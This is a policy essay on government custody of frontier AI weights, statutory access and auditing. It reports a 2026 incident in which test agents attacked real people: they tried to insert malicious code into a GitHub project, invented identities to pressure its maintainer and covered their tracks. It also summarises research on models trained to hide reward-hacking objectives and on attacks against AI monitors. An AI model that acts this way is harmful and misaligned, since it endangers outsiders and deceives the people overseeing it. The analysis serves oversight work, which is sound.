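The clearest case of a company's unpublished weights on a government machine is at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026), OpenAI's representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of its o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Venado is not connected to the wider internet, and it later moved to a classified network.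 Scientists at Los Alamos and the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, now use the model from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT.

Their work is mostly science. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) lists the study of ageing plutonium and guardrails against biological threats among Venado's purposes. It also says the laboratory had previously worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing the reasoning of OpenAI's models. Los Alamos therefore has both people who know how to test AI and a copy of a frontier company's weights, but its announcement doesn't mention using the copy to check OpenAI's claims or say whether staff may fine-tune the model or examine its activations. Scientists there might be able to chat with o3 without having access to its weights.

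Military use has since grown. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in May that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had agreed to deploy their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use". But a model on a classified network is not necessarily in government custody. When Claude was among the few language models approved for such networks, it ran on platforms and cloud services that Palantir and Amazon operated, with the government as a customer (Fortune, 2026).

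Neither AISI nor CAISI has said publicly that it holds the weights of an unreleased frontier model. Companies have agreed to give CAISI versions of their models with weaker guardrails or none, but they can do this through their own servers without handing over the weights. Venado shows that a frontier company will put its weights on a government machine when it wants the partnership. It is weaker evidence that a company would do the same for an institute that might publish embarrassing results.

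### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would set up a Department of Energy programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include the code, training data, weights, and details of the model's architecture and training.

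Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill defines deployment as providing a system to anyone outside the developer, so a company could keep using a model internally without breaking that rule. But the duty to hand over materials is separate, and it begins early because the bill counts a company as a developer once it has taken steps to start a training run. The Department could therefore ask for the weights of a model the company had no plans to release.

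The programme would run classified tests, attack the models as skilled criminals might, and arrange independent and blind assessments where feasible. It would also draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill doesn't specify how the Department must protect the weights or when it must delete them. The Department would collect materials about each developer's system to test that system, but the bill doesn't mention using one company's model to test another's. If the Department received Claude's weights under the bill, it could audit Claude but might need Anthropic's permission to use Claude to evaluate GPT models. The bill had not become law by February 2026.

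### How much the weights help

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025, describes the best-known experiment on what auditors gain from deeper access. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned from invented documents that reward models had strange biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate where it didn't belong. It then learned to exploit those biases and to hide that it was doing so.

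Four teams that had not been told the model's objective had three days to find it. Three of them had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only chat with the model through a server, had no training data, and failed. The successful teams studied the model's internal features, searched its training data, and prompted it in ways that exposed the objective.

This is good evidence that deep access helps, but weaker evidence that weights alone do, because the three successful teams also had the training data. That data included the documents that taught the model its objective, and a search for the right words could find them. An institute that downloads an open-weight model usually gets no training data, and a copy like the one at Los Alamos might not come with any either. With only four teams, it's also hard to separate the effect of access from differences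 in skill.

Later experiments separate the two better, and their results are mixed. *AuditBench* gave an automated investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, various tools for examining 56 models with planted behaviours, and allowed it ten guesses about each model. The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not read activations. That tool had a second model write many openings of plain text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools, which began the model's answer for it or had it write the user's next message, also passed 50%.

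Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to push the model's activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%.

Two other papers found similar results. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), tools that used a model's internals beat plain questioning, but in two test settings, starting the model's answer for it or having it write as the user worked more than 90% of the time. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use. All three of its internal tools helped an auditing agent find a racial bias, but altering the activations made the agent worse at finding an age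 bias.

Auditors still have good reason to want the weights. *AuditBench* found that some failures occurred because the investigating agent ignored or misread the right evidence from its tools, so human experts or a stronger agent might do better with the same tools. The methods that worked best don't read activations, but they do require full control over the text that goes into the model. A commercial chat service may not let a tester write the start of the model's answer or drop the chat format, whereas a tester who runs the weights can do both without asking permission.

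Fine-tuning is another reason to want government-run copies. It exposed Cedar after 160 hours of other methods had failed. A developer can offer fine-tuning through its servers, but it would then see the testers' examples, which might reveal what they suspect. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that full access allows the most accurate evaluations because it gives testers many more methods to choose from. The evidence supports the claim that testers get more methods, but how much this improves accuracy depends on the fault and on whether the testers know which method to use.

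### Theft, trade secrets and more places to defend

The developers' main objection is that someone might steal the weights. A thief with a copy can run the model indefinitely, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND, an American research institute, warned that if AI improved quickly, adequate security would need heavy investment, starting at once. Each extra copy gives thieves another target, and they need to steal only one. If America, Britain and the European Union each demanded a copy, the security of the weights would depend on whichever of the three protected them least well.

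*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that these partnerships spread sensitive data across organisations with uneven security and make any theft more serious. It accepts that the link with nuclear weapons work might deter some attackers, but says that an attack that did happen would be more likely to escalate.

Trade secrets are a separate worry, because an honest official can leak them without any break-in. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. These include theft, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after the test is over. The study, which Google supported, was about private evaluators, not governments. But the purpose of government custody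 is continuing access, so a government couldn't remove that risk by closing an account. An official who later joined a rival company would also take some knowledge of the model with them.

To run a model, an institute needs the weights and enough information about the architecture to load them. It doesn't need the training data, which may reveal more about how the company got its results. But the hidden-objectives experiment suggests that training data may be among the most useful things an auditor can have. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let officials ask for everything, which would help auditors most but leave developers with the least secrecy.

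Supporters of custody can point to Venado at Los Alamos. A laboratory that guards nuclear weapons data already has closed networks, vetted staff and armed guards, and OpenAI evidently considered them sufficient for o3. The argument is persuasive for Los Alamos, but few testing institutes have comparable security. A company's security chief would surely also bring up the July 2026 incident in AISI's cyber tests, although it was a failure to contain agents rather than a theft of weights. An institute could respond by keeping the weights at a secure government site and sending its testers there, though this would be less convenient.

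Alternatively, the weights could stay with the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends on-site evaluation, or deep access through the developer's servers, as ways to lower the risk. Some risk remains with both, because someone who can read enough of a model's internal numbers may be able to reconstruct parts of it. On-site inspection also loses much of the advantage of custody, because the developer owns the machines, can watch the tests, and decides when the visit ends. The testers would at least want to record a hash of the weights they examined, to check later whether the company had released the same model.

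The objections are weakest for an older model that the government wants only as an evaluator. A thief would gain less from it, since competing models have probably caught up, and the institute wouldn't need its training data. The objections are strongest for an unreleased model under test, which is also the model auditors most need to examine. Auditors could get much of what a permanent copy offers by inspecting that model on the developer's premises for a few weeks, as long as the developer can't refuse the visit.

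## The case for guaranteed access and outside auditors

Developers can turn away testers who have access only by agreement, so some companies, legislators and researchers want governments to guarantee access by statute and to find people skilled enough to use it. They say little about government-held models, but their proposals imply that owning one wouldn't solve the main problems, which are access and expertise.

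Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define auditing as outsiders checking a company's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They warn that an accurate audit of one model can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company. A company has many models at once, and its own staff may use one with fewer restrictions than the version it gives to testers. It may loosen a filter or add a tool the week after the test. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once software links it to other tools. Strong security around the public product also doesn't protect weights on a poorly secured research server.

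A better evaluator model wouldn't find most of these problems, because they don't show up in a conversation with the audited model. Someone has to compare the tested version with the deployed one, read the company's records and interview its staff. An outsider checking Anthropic's judgement that errors in its own processes posed no significant risk, for example, would mainly need the records of those errors.

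### What American law might guarantee

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and provide it with classified computers that can run frontier model evaluations. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test the models' abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release a model. The developer would also publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty.

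OpenAI also wants large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and wants CAISI-certified organisations to assess these developers periodically. The assessments would cover powerful models that companies use only internally, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

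A developer that asks for compulsory testing is conceding something, but fairly little when the test can't stop a release. The blueprint is also vague about what access CAISI would get. The classified computers suggest that CAISI might run the models itself, but OpenAI doesn't propose requiring developers to hand over weights, permit fine-tuning or supply a version without refusals. A law that copied this wording might let a company comply by giving CAISI an account on the company's own servers. The developer would still supply the access, but could no longer refuse it altogether.

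Three proposals in Congress go further, though none was law in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government decides in advance.

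The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes the original July bill, which had sponsors from both parties. Developers' duties increased with their size and included independent audits and incident reports. In November, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a revised version that added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It sets no binding federal safety standards, and private "independent verification organizations" would do the testing.

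Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would also use private verifiers, but it would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already argued for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put the government's own evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before release and before a company's own staff began to use them. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained abilities or require human oversight of its research. Of the three, this comes closest to providing what supporters of government custody of weights hope to gain from it, because the evaluators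 would see the current model rather than last year's copy. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until the summer of 2028.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU already has a right of access in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act lets the Commission request access through the developer's servers or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale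 in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it.

Companies that sign a Code of Practice promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define appropriate access. A developer and an evaluator could therefore both claim to follow the Code while disagreeing about whether the evaluator may fine-tune the model.

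The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. It is therefore less clear how far the Commission's powers extend to models that a company uses only internally. The SAFE AI draft explicitly covers such models.

### How much an auditor needs to see

"Access" can range from using a chat window to having full access to the data centre. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how confident the auditor can be in the result. They estimated in January 2026 when each level would be feasible, and their estimates for the top two assume heavy investment soon after that date.

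| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor may still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through the developer's servers, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
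| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training data and logs; records of compute use; staff in several departments | Trouble in whatever the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, the training data, and any system or decision the auditor asks about | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
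| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Government testers do not always get even level 1 access, which includes the model's reasoning. Souly and colleagues could not see that reasoning when they tested GPT-5.

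At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests to see whether the company ran them as described, and checks statistically that the audited model is the one customers use. But the auditor still assumes the company isn't lying. Only levels 3 and 4 address deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues wrote that level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time. They very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million a year for higher levels.

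They also want to prevent the developer from watching the tests. One way to do this is with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that hides its contents from the machine's owner. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried evaluations in which an enclave protected both the model and the test, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. If the method worked for a frontier model, an institute could keep its questions private without holding the weights, which would remove one of the main reasons for wanting custody.

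### What each kind of access puts at risk

Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence institute RUSI, use a matrix to set out the security risks that developers take on by granting access. It pairs kinds of access with risks and gives most pairs a rating of low, medium or high, which the team calls indicative. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm and that, without it, the harm would be much harder to bring about.

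No kind of access is free of risk. Sending a model ordinary prompts is among the safest overall, but it carries a medium risk of theft, because someone who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation. Reading the model's internals carries a high risk of theft, and seeing the training data carries a high risk that someone could rebuild the model's abilities. Permission to change the model's internals, including by fine-tuning, is the riskiest kind of access.

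The riskiest kinds of access are also among the most useful to auditors, as the Cedar and hidden-objectives experiments suggest. But the matrix may overstate how risky fine-tuning has to be. Much of the danger is that an intruder could plant a fault in a model that customers use, and an auditor who alters a disposable copy in a sealed environment can't do that. Hurel and colleagues recommend such an environment, along with passwords that expire automatically and a review of what the auditor did in each session.

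The last of these conflicts with what Brundage and colleagues want, because a developer that reviews the auditor's sessions for signs of theft also learns what the auditor is testing. An outside body could keep the logs and open them only when it suspected a theft, but both the developer and the auditor would have to trust it.

### Private auditors or civil servants

A government with a right of access still has to decide who uses it. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House, argues for licensed private auditors in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He wrote it after the administration restricted the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and he complained that there was no standard a company could try to meet. He discloses an affiliation with Fathom, which promotes independent verifiers, and an upcoming job at OpenAI, but presents the proposal as his own. He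 is also one of many co-authors listed on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Ball prefers private bodies for three reasons. They could pay far more than government salary scales allow. They could buy large amounts of compute quickly, which the law often prevents agencies from doing. And foreign governments might accept their findings more readily than those of an American agency whose policy changes with each president. A federal agency or council would license the auditors, perhaps with separate bodies for cyber risks, biological risks and recursive self-improvement. The law could require large developers to hold a certificate, or encourage them to get one by protecting certified companies from some lawsuits or limiting government purchases to their models.

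He would audit the company rather than each model. Companies make many models, and he expects that weights may one day change weekly or even continuously, and differ between users. A copy held by the government would then go out of date almost immediately, and an auditor who stayed inside the company would know more than an institute that held the copy.

Ball acknowledges the obvious objection that his auditors would begin by checking whether companies follow safety plans the companies wrote themselves. He answers that nobody yet knows how to write a very good standard, that the companies are best placed to try, and that auditors would learn enough from the audits to improve on the companies' standards. That is a fair reason to start with the companies' plans, but it gives less reason to expect auditors to move beyond them, because a company with a weak plan would be content with a certificate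 for following it.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in its critique of OpenAI's blueprint, questions whether private auditors are needed. There are only about five frontier companies, and it thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new auditing profession. AISI's record supports this to some extent, since the government institute did hire people who could carry out the sabotage study. Ball's account of CAISI is evidence against relying on government. He writes that senior officials fired a new director within days, and that the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of a crisis over frontier models. Better pay wouldn't have prevented either. The stronger argument for private auditors may be that a president can't shut them down so easily, although under Ball's plan the government could still revoke their licences.

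Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to a statement in Capitol Releases. Competition would help if customers and insurers chose the auditor, but auditors may compete to be lenient if developers choose them.

### Deadlines, borders and fees

OpenAI's deadline favours the developer when the tester is understaffed. The Institute for Security and Technology says the requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. A company could send three models in one month or be slow to set up the testers' access, and the blueprint makes no exception for delays the company causes. Without a deadline, though, a slow agency could hold up a harmless model for months, and Ball notes that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release. A law could address both concerns by counting the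 time only from when the testers have working access, and by requiring the developer to cooperate until the test is finished, even if it has already released the model. MONITOR's licensing would instead put the pressure on the developer, which would have to wait.

Access is harder to guarantee across borders. An American statute would not guarantee access for AISI. Britain could pass its own and make access a condition of selling AI in the country, as the EU can, but a company might be more willing to give up British customers for a while than European ones. If Washington asked companies to withhold a model, as IPPR reports it has done, the request would conflict with a British right of access, and most of the company's staff, servers and weights would be in America.

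Similar laws in several countries might help. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks, but a duty to let foreigners examine the model is much harder to agree on. Ball's private auditors could work for several governments at once, but they would still need an American licence and entry to American offices, which would limit their independence from Washington.

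A private auditor's income may also depend on the company it is judging. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, but that this rule isn't enough because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that one could easily supply a larger share of an AI auditor's fees. At level 3, the money would have to come from someone other than the audited company.

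Most current plans do not go this far. Anthropic's draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the pay did not depend on the results, a safeguard that Brundage and colleagues consider insufficient. Six companies, listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agreement is non-binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A regulator could stop auditors from depending on the developers they audit for pay by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors itself.

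Auditors' dependence on companies for access is easier to fix by law, because a company required to admit at least one auditor can't punish a harsh report by refusing them all. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds something without good reason, as financial auditors do.

### Whose AI the auditor would use

All these plans assume that auditors will use AI. OpenAI wants assessors to use it, Ball imagines AI that audits a company continuously, and Brundage and colleagues want to automate procedures wherever they can. None of them specifies whose AI it should be. The independence rules in *Frontier AI Auditing* cover fees, shareholdings, consulting work and moves between jobs. An auditor could follow all of these rules and still use Claude to grade every transcript in an audit of Claude.

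The omission is more serious because the paper also suggests that an AI system might summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to show to auditors. If that system were the company's own model, the auditors would be relying on the company's product to tell them what was in the company's secret files. The top assurance level does call for several audit teams with "no shared dependencies". Taken literally, this would stop two teams from using the same evaluator model, but one of them could still use the developer's.

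Using a competitor's model also raises a confidentiality problem. An auditor who tested an unreleased OpenAI model with Claude might send the OpenAI model's answers to Anthropic's servers, and OpenAI would have good reason to object. Hurel and colleagues ask evaluators to have policies for storing and transmitting transcripts, but their matrix covers access to the audited model and has no entry for the auditor's own tools.

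A private auditor can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own machines, if it can afford them and the model is good enough. A government could also supply the tools. OpenAI suggests that CAISI give grants to new assessment organisations, and CAISI could also lend them an evaluator model and the computers to run it on. A regulator that licensed the auditors could require them to disclose which models they used and for which parts of the audit.

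## Whether cooperation has held in Britain and the United States

A government hardly needs a law on access, let alone its own model, if developers keep letting its testers examine their models and the testers can publish what they find. Britain and the United States have so far relied on developers' goodwill. In Britain, the companies cooperated until the American government asked them to wait. They still cooperate in the United States, but the centre that tests their models has stopped publishing its results.

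### What AISI got by asking

AISI was testing models before their release by February 2024, a few months after its founding. AISI says it agreed with its American counterpart in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, staff and model access. Their first joint reports covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. A research agreement with Google DeepMind followed in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models.

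The tests found many faults. Raconteur, a British business magazine, reports 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models, which AISI did not name. Every model could be jailbroken, and the attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29 attempts. Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can automate the attempts and may need only one to work.

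Developers say they have used such findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The UK government states more generally that AISI's findings are used to strengthen safeguards. This is hard to check, because the government does not identify the flaws or say whether the same attacks still worked after the repair. OpenAI's report is better evidence because it covers specific flaws and how quickly the company fixed them.

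Some of AISI's access went well beyond what ordinary customers get. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their own AI systems. A company that allows this shows outsiders how someone might get past its defences. AISI can also have developers switch off their cyber filters for its tests.

AISI says that developers keep working with it because its evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real risks. That is probably part of the reason, but the companies also get skilled attackers to look for their mistakes at public expense, and a government satisfied with voluntary testing has less reason to legislate. These motives are fairly durable, but they are weaker when a finding might delay a release than when AISI finds a bug that the company can fix in a day.

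### What AISI was not shown

The completeness of this access is difficult to judge, because a list of the models AISI tested doesn't show which others it requested or how long it waited for access. Testing more than 30 models would be an excellent record if developers had released 35 comparable models in that time, but a poor one if they had released 100.

The public has seen even less. Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations published for the 22 models. AISI has published more since then, including cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. There are good reasons to keep some results private, because others could use a full description of a jailbreak to repeat it. But an institute that depends on invitations has another reason to be discreet, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a missing report.

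Timing is another limit. In October 2024, AISI welcomed the move to pre-deployment testing but thought a more sophisticated approach would be to test systems at intervals throughout their lives. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI warned that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. If a company has already used a model internally for months to write code, access shortly before release comes too late.

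The same document says that AISI is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, but wants to help industry agree on good practice, which might later inform formal standards. AISI was therefore still relying on cooperation in October 2026, even though events that summer and early autumn had badly strained that cooperation.

### The incident of July 2026

AISI itself caused the first strain on cooperation. The July cyber test compared seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools for the task, and in 10 of 122 runs agents acted against outsiders.

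Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. UK AISI catalogued 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the files, and one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human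 vigilance had prevented it.

AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve by legitimate means. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need the instruction. But some agents attacked people even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic and OpenAI worked with AISI on the investigation, though they might reasonably have stopped lending it models after it let one attack strangers. AISI evidently also had enough access to Mythos 5 to run it again in simulated copies of the original test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if the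 researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. It confirms that the count was nine runs out of 43 and that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. Two bodies with different interests therefore examined the same conduct and both published their accounts, which is about as much as a voluntary arrangement can be expected to produce. It may have helped that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own, which left them poorly placed to complain about AISI's.

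UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced that it had made the changes it promised, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. Besides the tighter network controls and live monitoring, it had changed how it designs the tests.

The live monitor creates a new dependence. AISI wanted a monitor that could flag or block actions as they happened, and risky tests can't safely start without one. If the monitor is a frontier model on a company's servers, that company could halt AISI's most dangerous tests, including tests of a competitor's model, by withdrawing access. This is a better argument for a government-held evaluator model than most in the sovereignty debate, provided that such a model is good enough to recognise an attack.

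### The autumn of 2026

The second strain came from Washington. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI. People in Britain feared that Washington would soon be the only place where anyone reviewed frontier AI.

Anthropic's announcement suggested that this happened because the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The company was working with the US government to give more domestic and foreign partners access. At first it had looked as if Anthropic was avoiding the tester, which had published an embarrassing report about its previous model five weeks earlier.

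On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. An official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

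The security argument has some force, because a model that can break into networks is dangerous to any country that hasn't yet repaired its own, and the July incident had shown that a test could spill onto the internet. But the claim of a settled policy is hard to reconcile with the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that the two countries' institutes ran in 2024. Letting the Americans go first might have been tolerable if they had been quick. In September 2026 their testing centre had no permanent director and about an eighth of AISI's budget, so AISI would have had to wait for a much smaller organisation to finish.

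As far as the public could tell, the hold ended on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report. The Telegraph broke the news, and the Straits Times carried it in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the administration. AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for longer than 17 days, since Anthropic's decision was reported 32 days before the reversal.

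Britain regained access through lobbying. According to the Telegraph, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had pressed for the change. He credited a recent summit with King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when a journalist asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

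He was right to be careful. After a successful summit, a minister persuaded an administration that happened to be softening its position on AI safety. The reported settlement would not stop the same office from making the same request about the next model.

UK AISI soon resumed work, and on 2 December it reported from its pre-deployment testing that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. Such a finding depends on comparing successive models, so the series has a gap if a model arrives late or not at all.

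### What the hold cost

A seventeen-day delay can take up the whole period that matters for a pre-deployment test, because a company may finish a model, release it and have thousands of customers using it before the testers get access. AISI can still examine the model afterwards, but any advice about whether to release it, or what to fix first, comes too late. Some American organisations already had Mythos 5.1 when the news of Anthropic's decision broke.

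Mythos 5.1 was also an unfortunate model to miss, because its predecessor had been responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in July. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. At that point AISI could not make a similar comparison for Mythos 5.1 to check whether Anthropic had corrected its predecessor's behaviour.

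The loss was smaller than it might have been because AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests until the end of September. It would mainly have affected AISI's other work, such as testing safeguards or looking for sabotage.

Anthropic appears to have complied with a request that had no reported legal force. A sceptic would conclude that AISI's access lasted only until it became inconvenient. A more charitable reading, which seems more plausible, is that no company in Anthropic's position would defy the White House over a foreign tester. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company had reason to think that a request might become an order. This reading is hardly more reassuring for Britain, because even a developer that wants to cooperate may not be able to.

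### The American centre: more companies, fewer reports

Cooperation began in much the same way in the United States. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 the Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and reached new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

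Voluntary access in the United States has been a success if judged only by the number of companies taking part. It survived a change of president and the renaming of the centre, then spread to most American frontier developers. The new agreements came the month after the centre lost a director within days of hiring him. The companies apparently wanted a relationship with the federal government and cared little who ran the centre.

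An executive order on frontier AI followed in June. Such an order directs federal agencies, but a later president can revoke it without Congress, so it gives the centre a less secure legal basis than a statute would.

In November, the Associated Press described the centre's worsening condition in a story published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The director who replaced the one fired in April resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since also served as the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

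The centre was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its name had already lost the word "safety" in 2025. The new name puts innovation first, and a body that promotes an industry has a reason to be gentle when reporting on it, though a name proves little about what the centre's testers do.

The change in who directs the staff matters more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of the April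 firing. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but both describe a shift towards White House direction of the staff.

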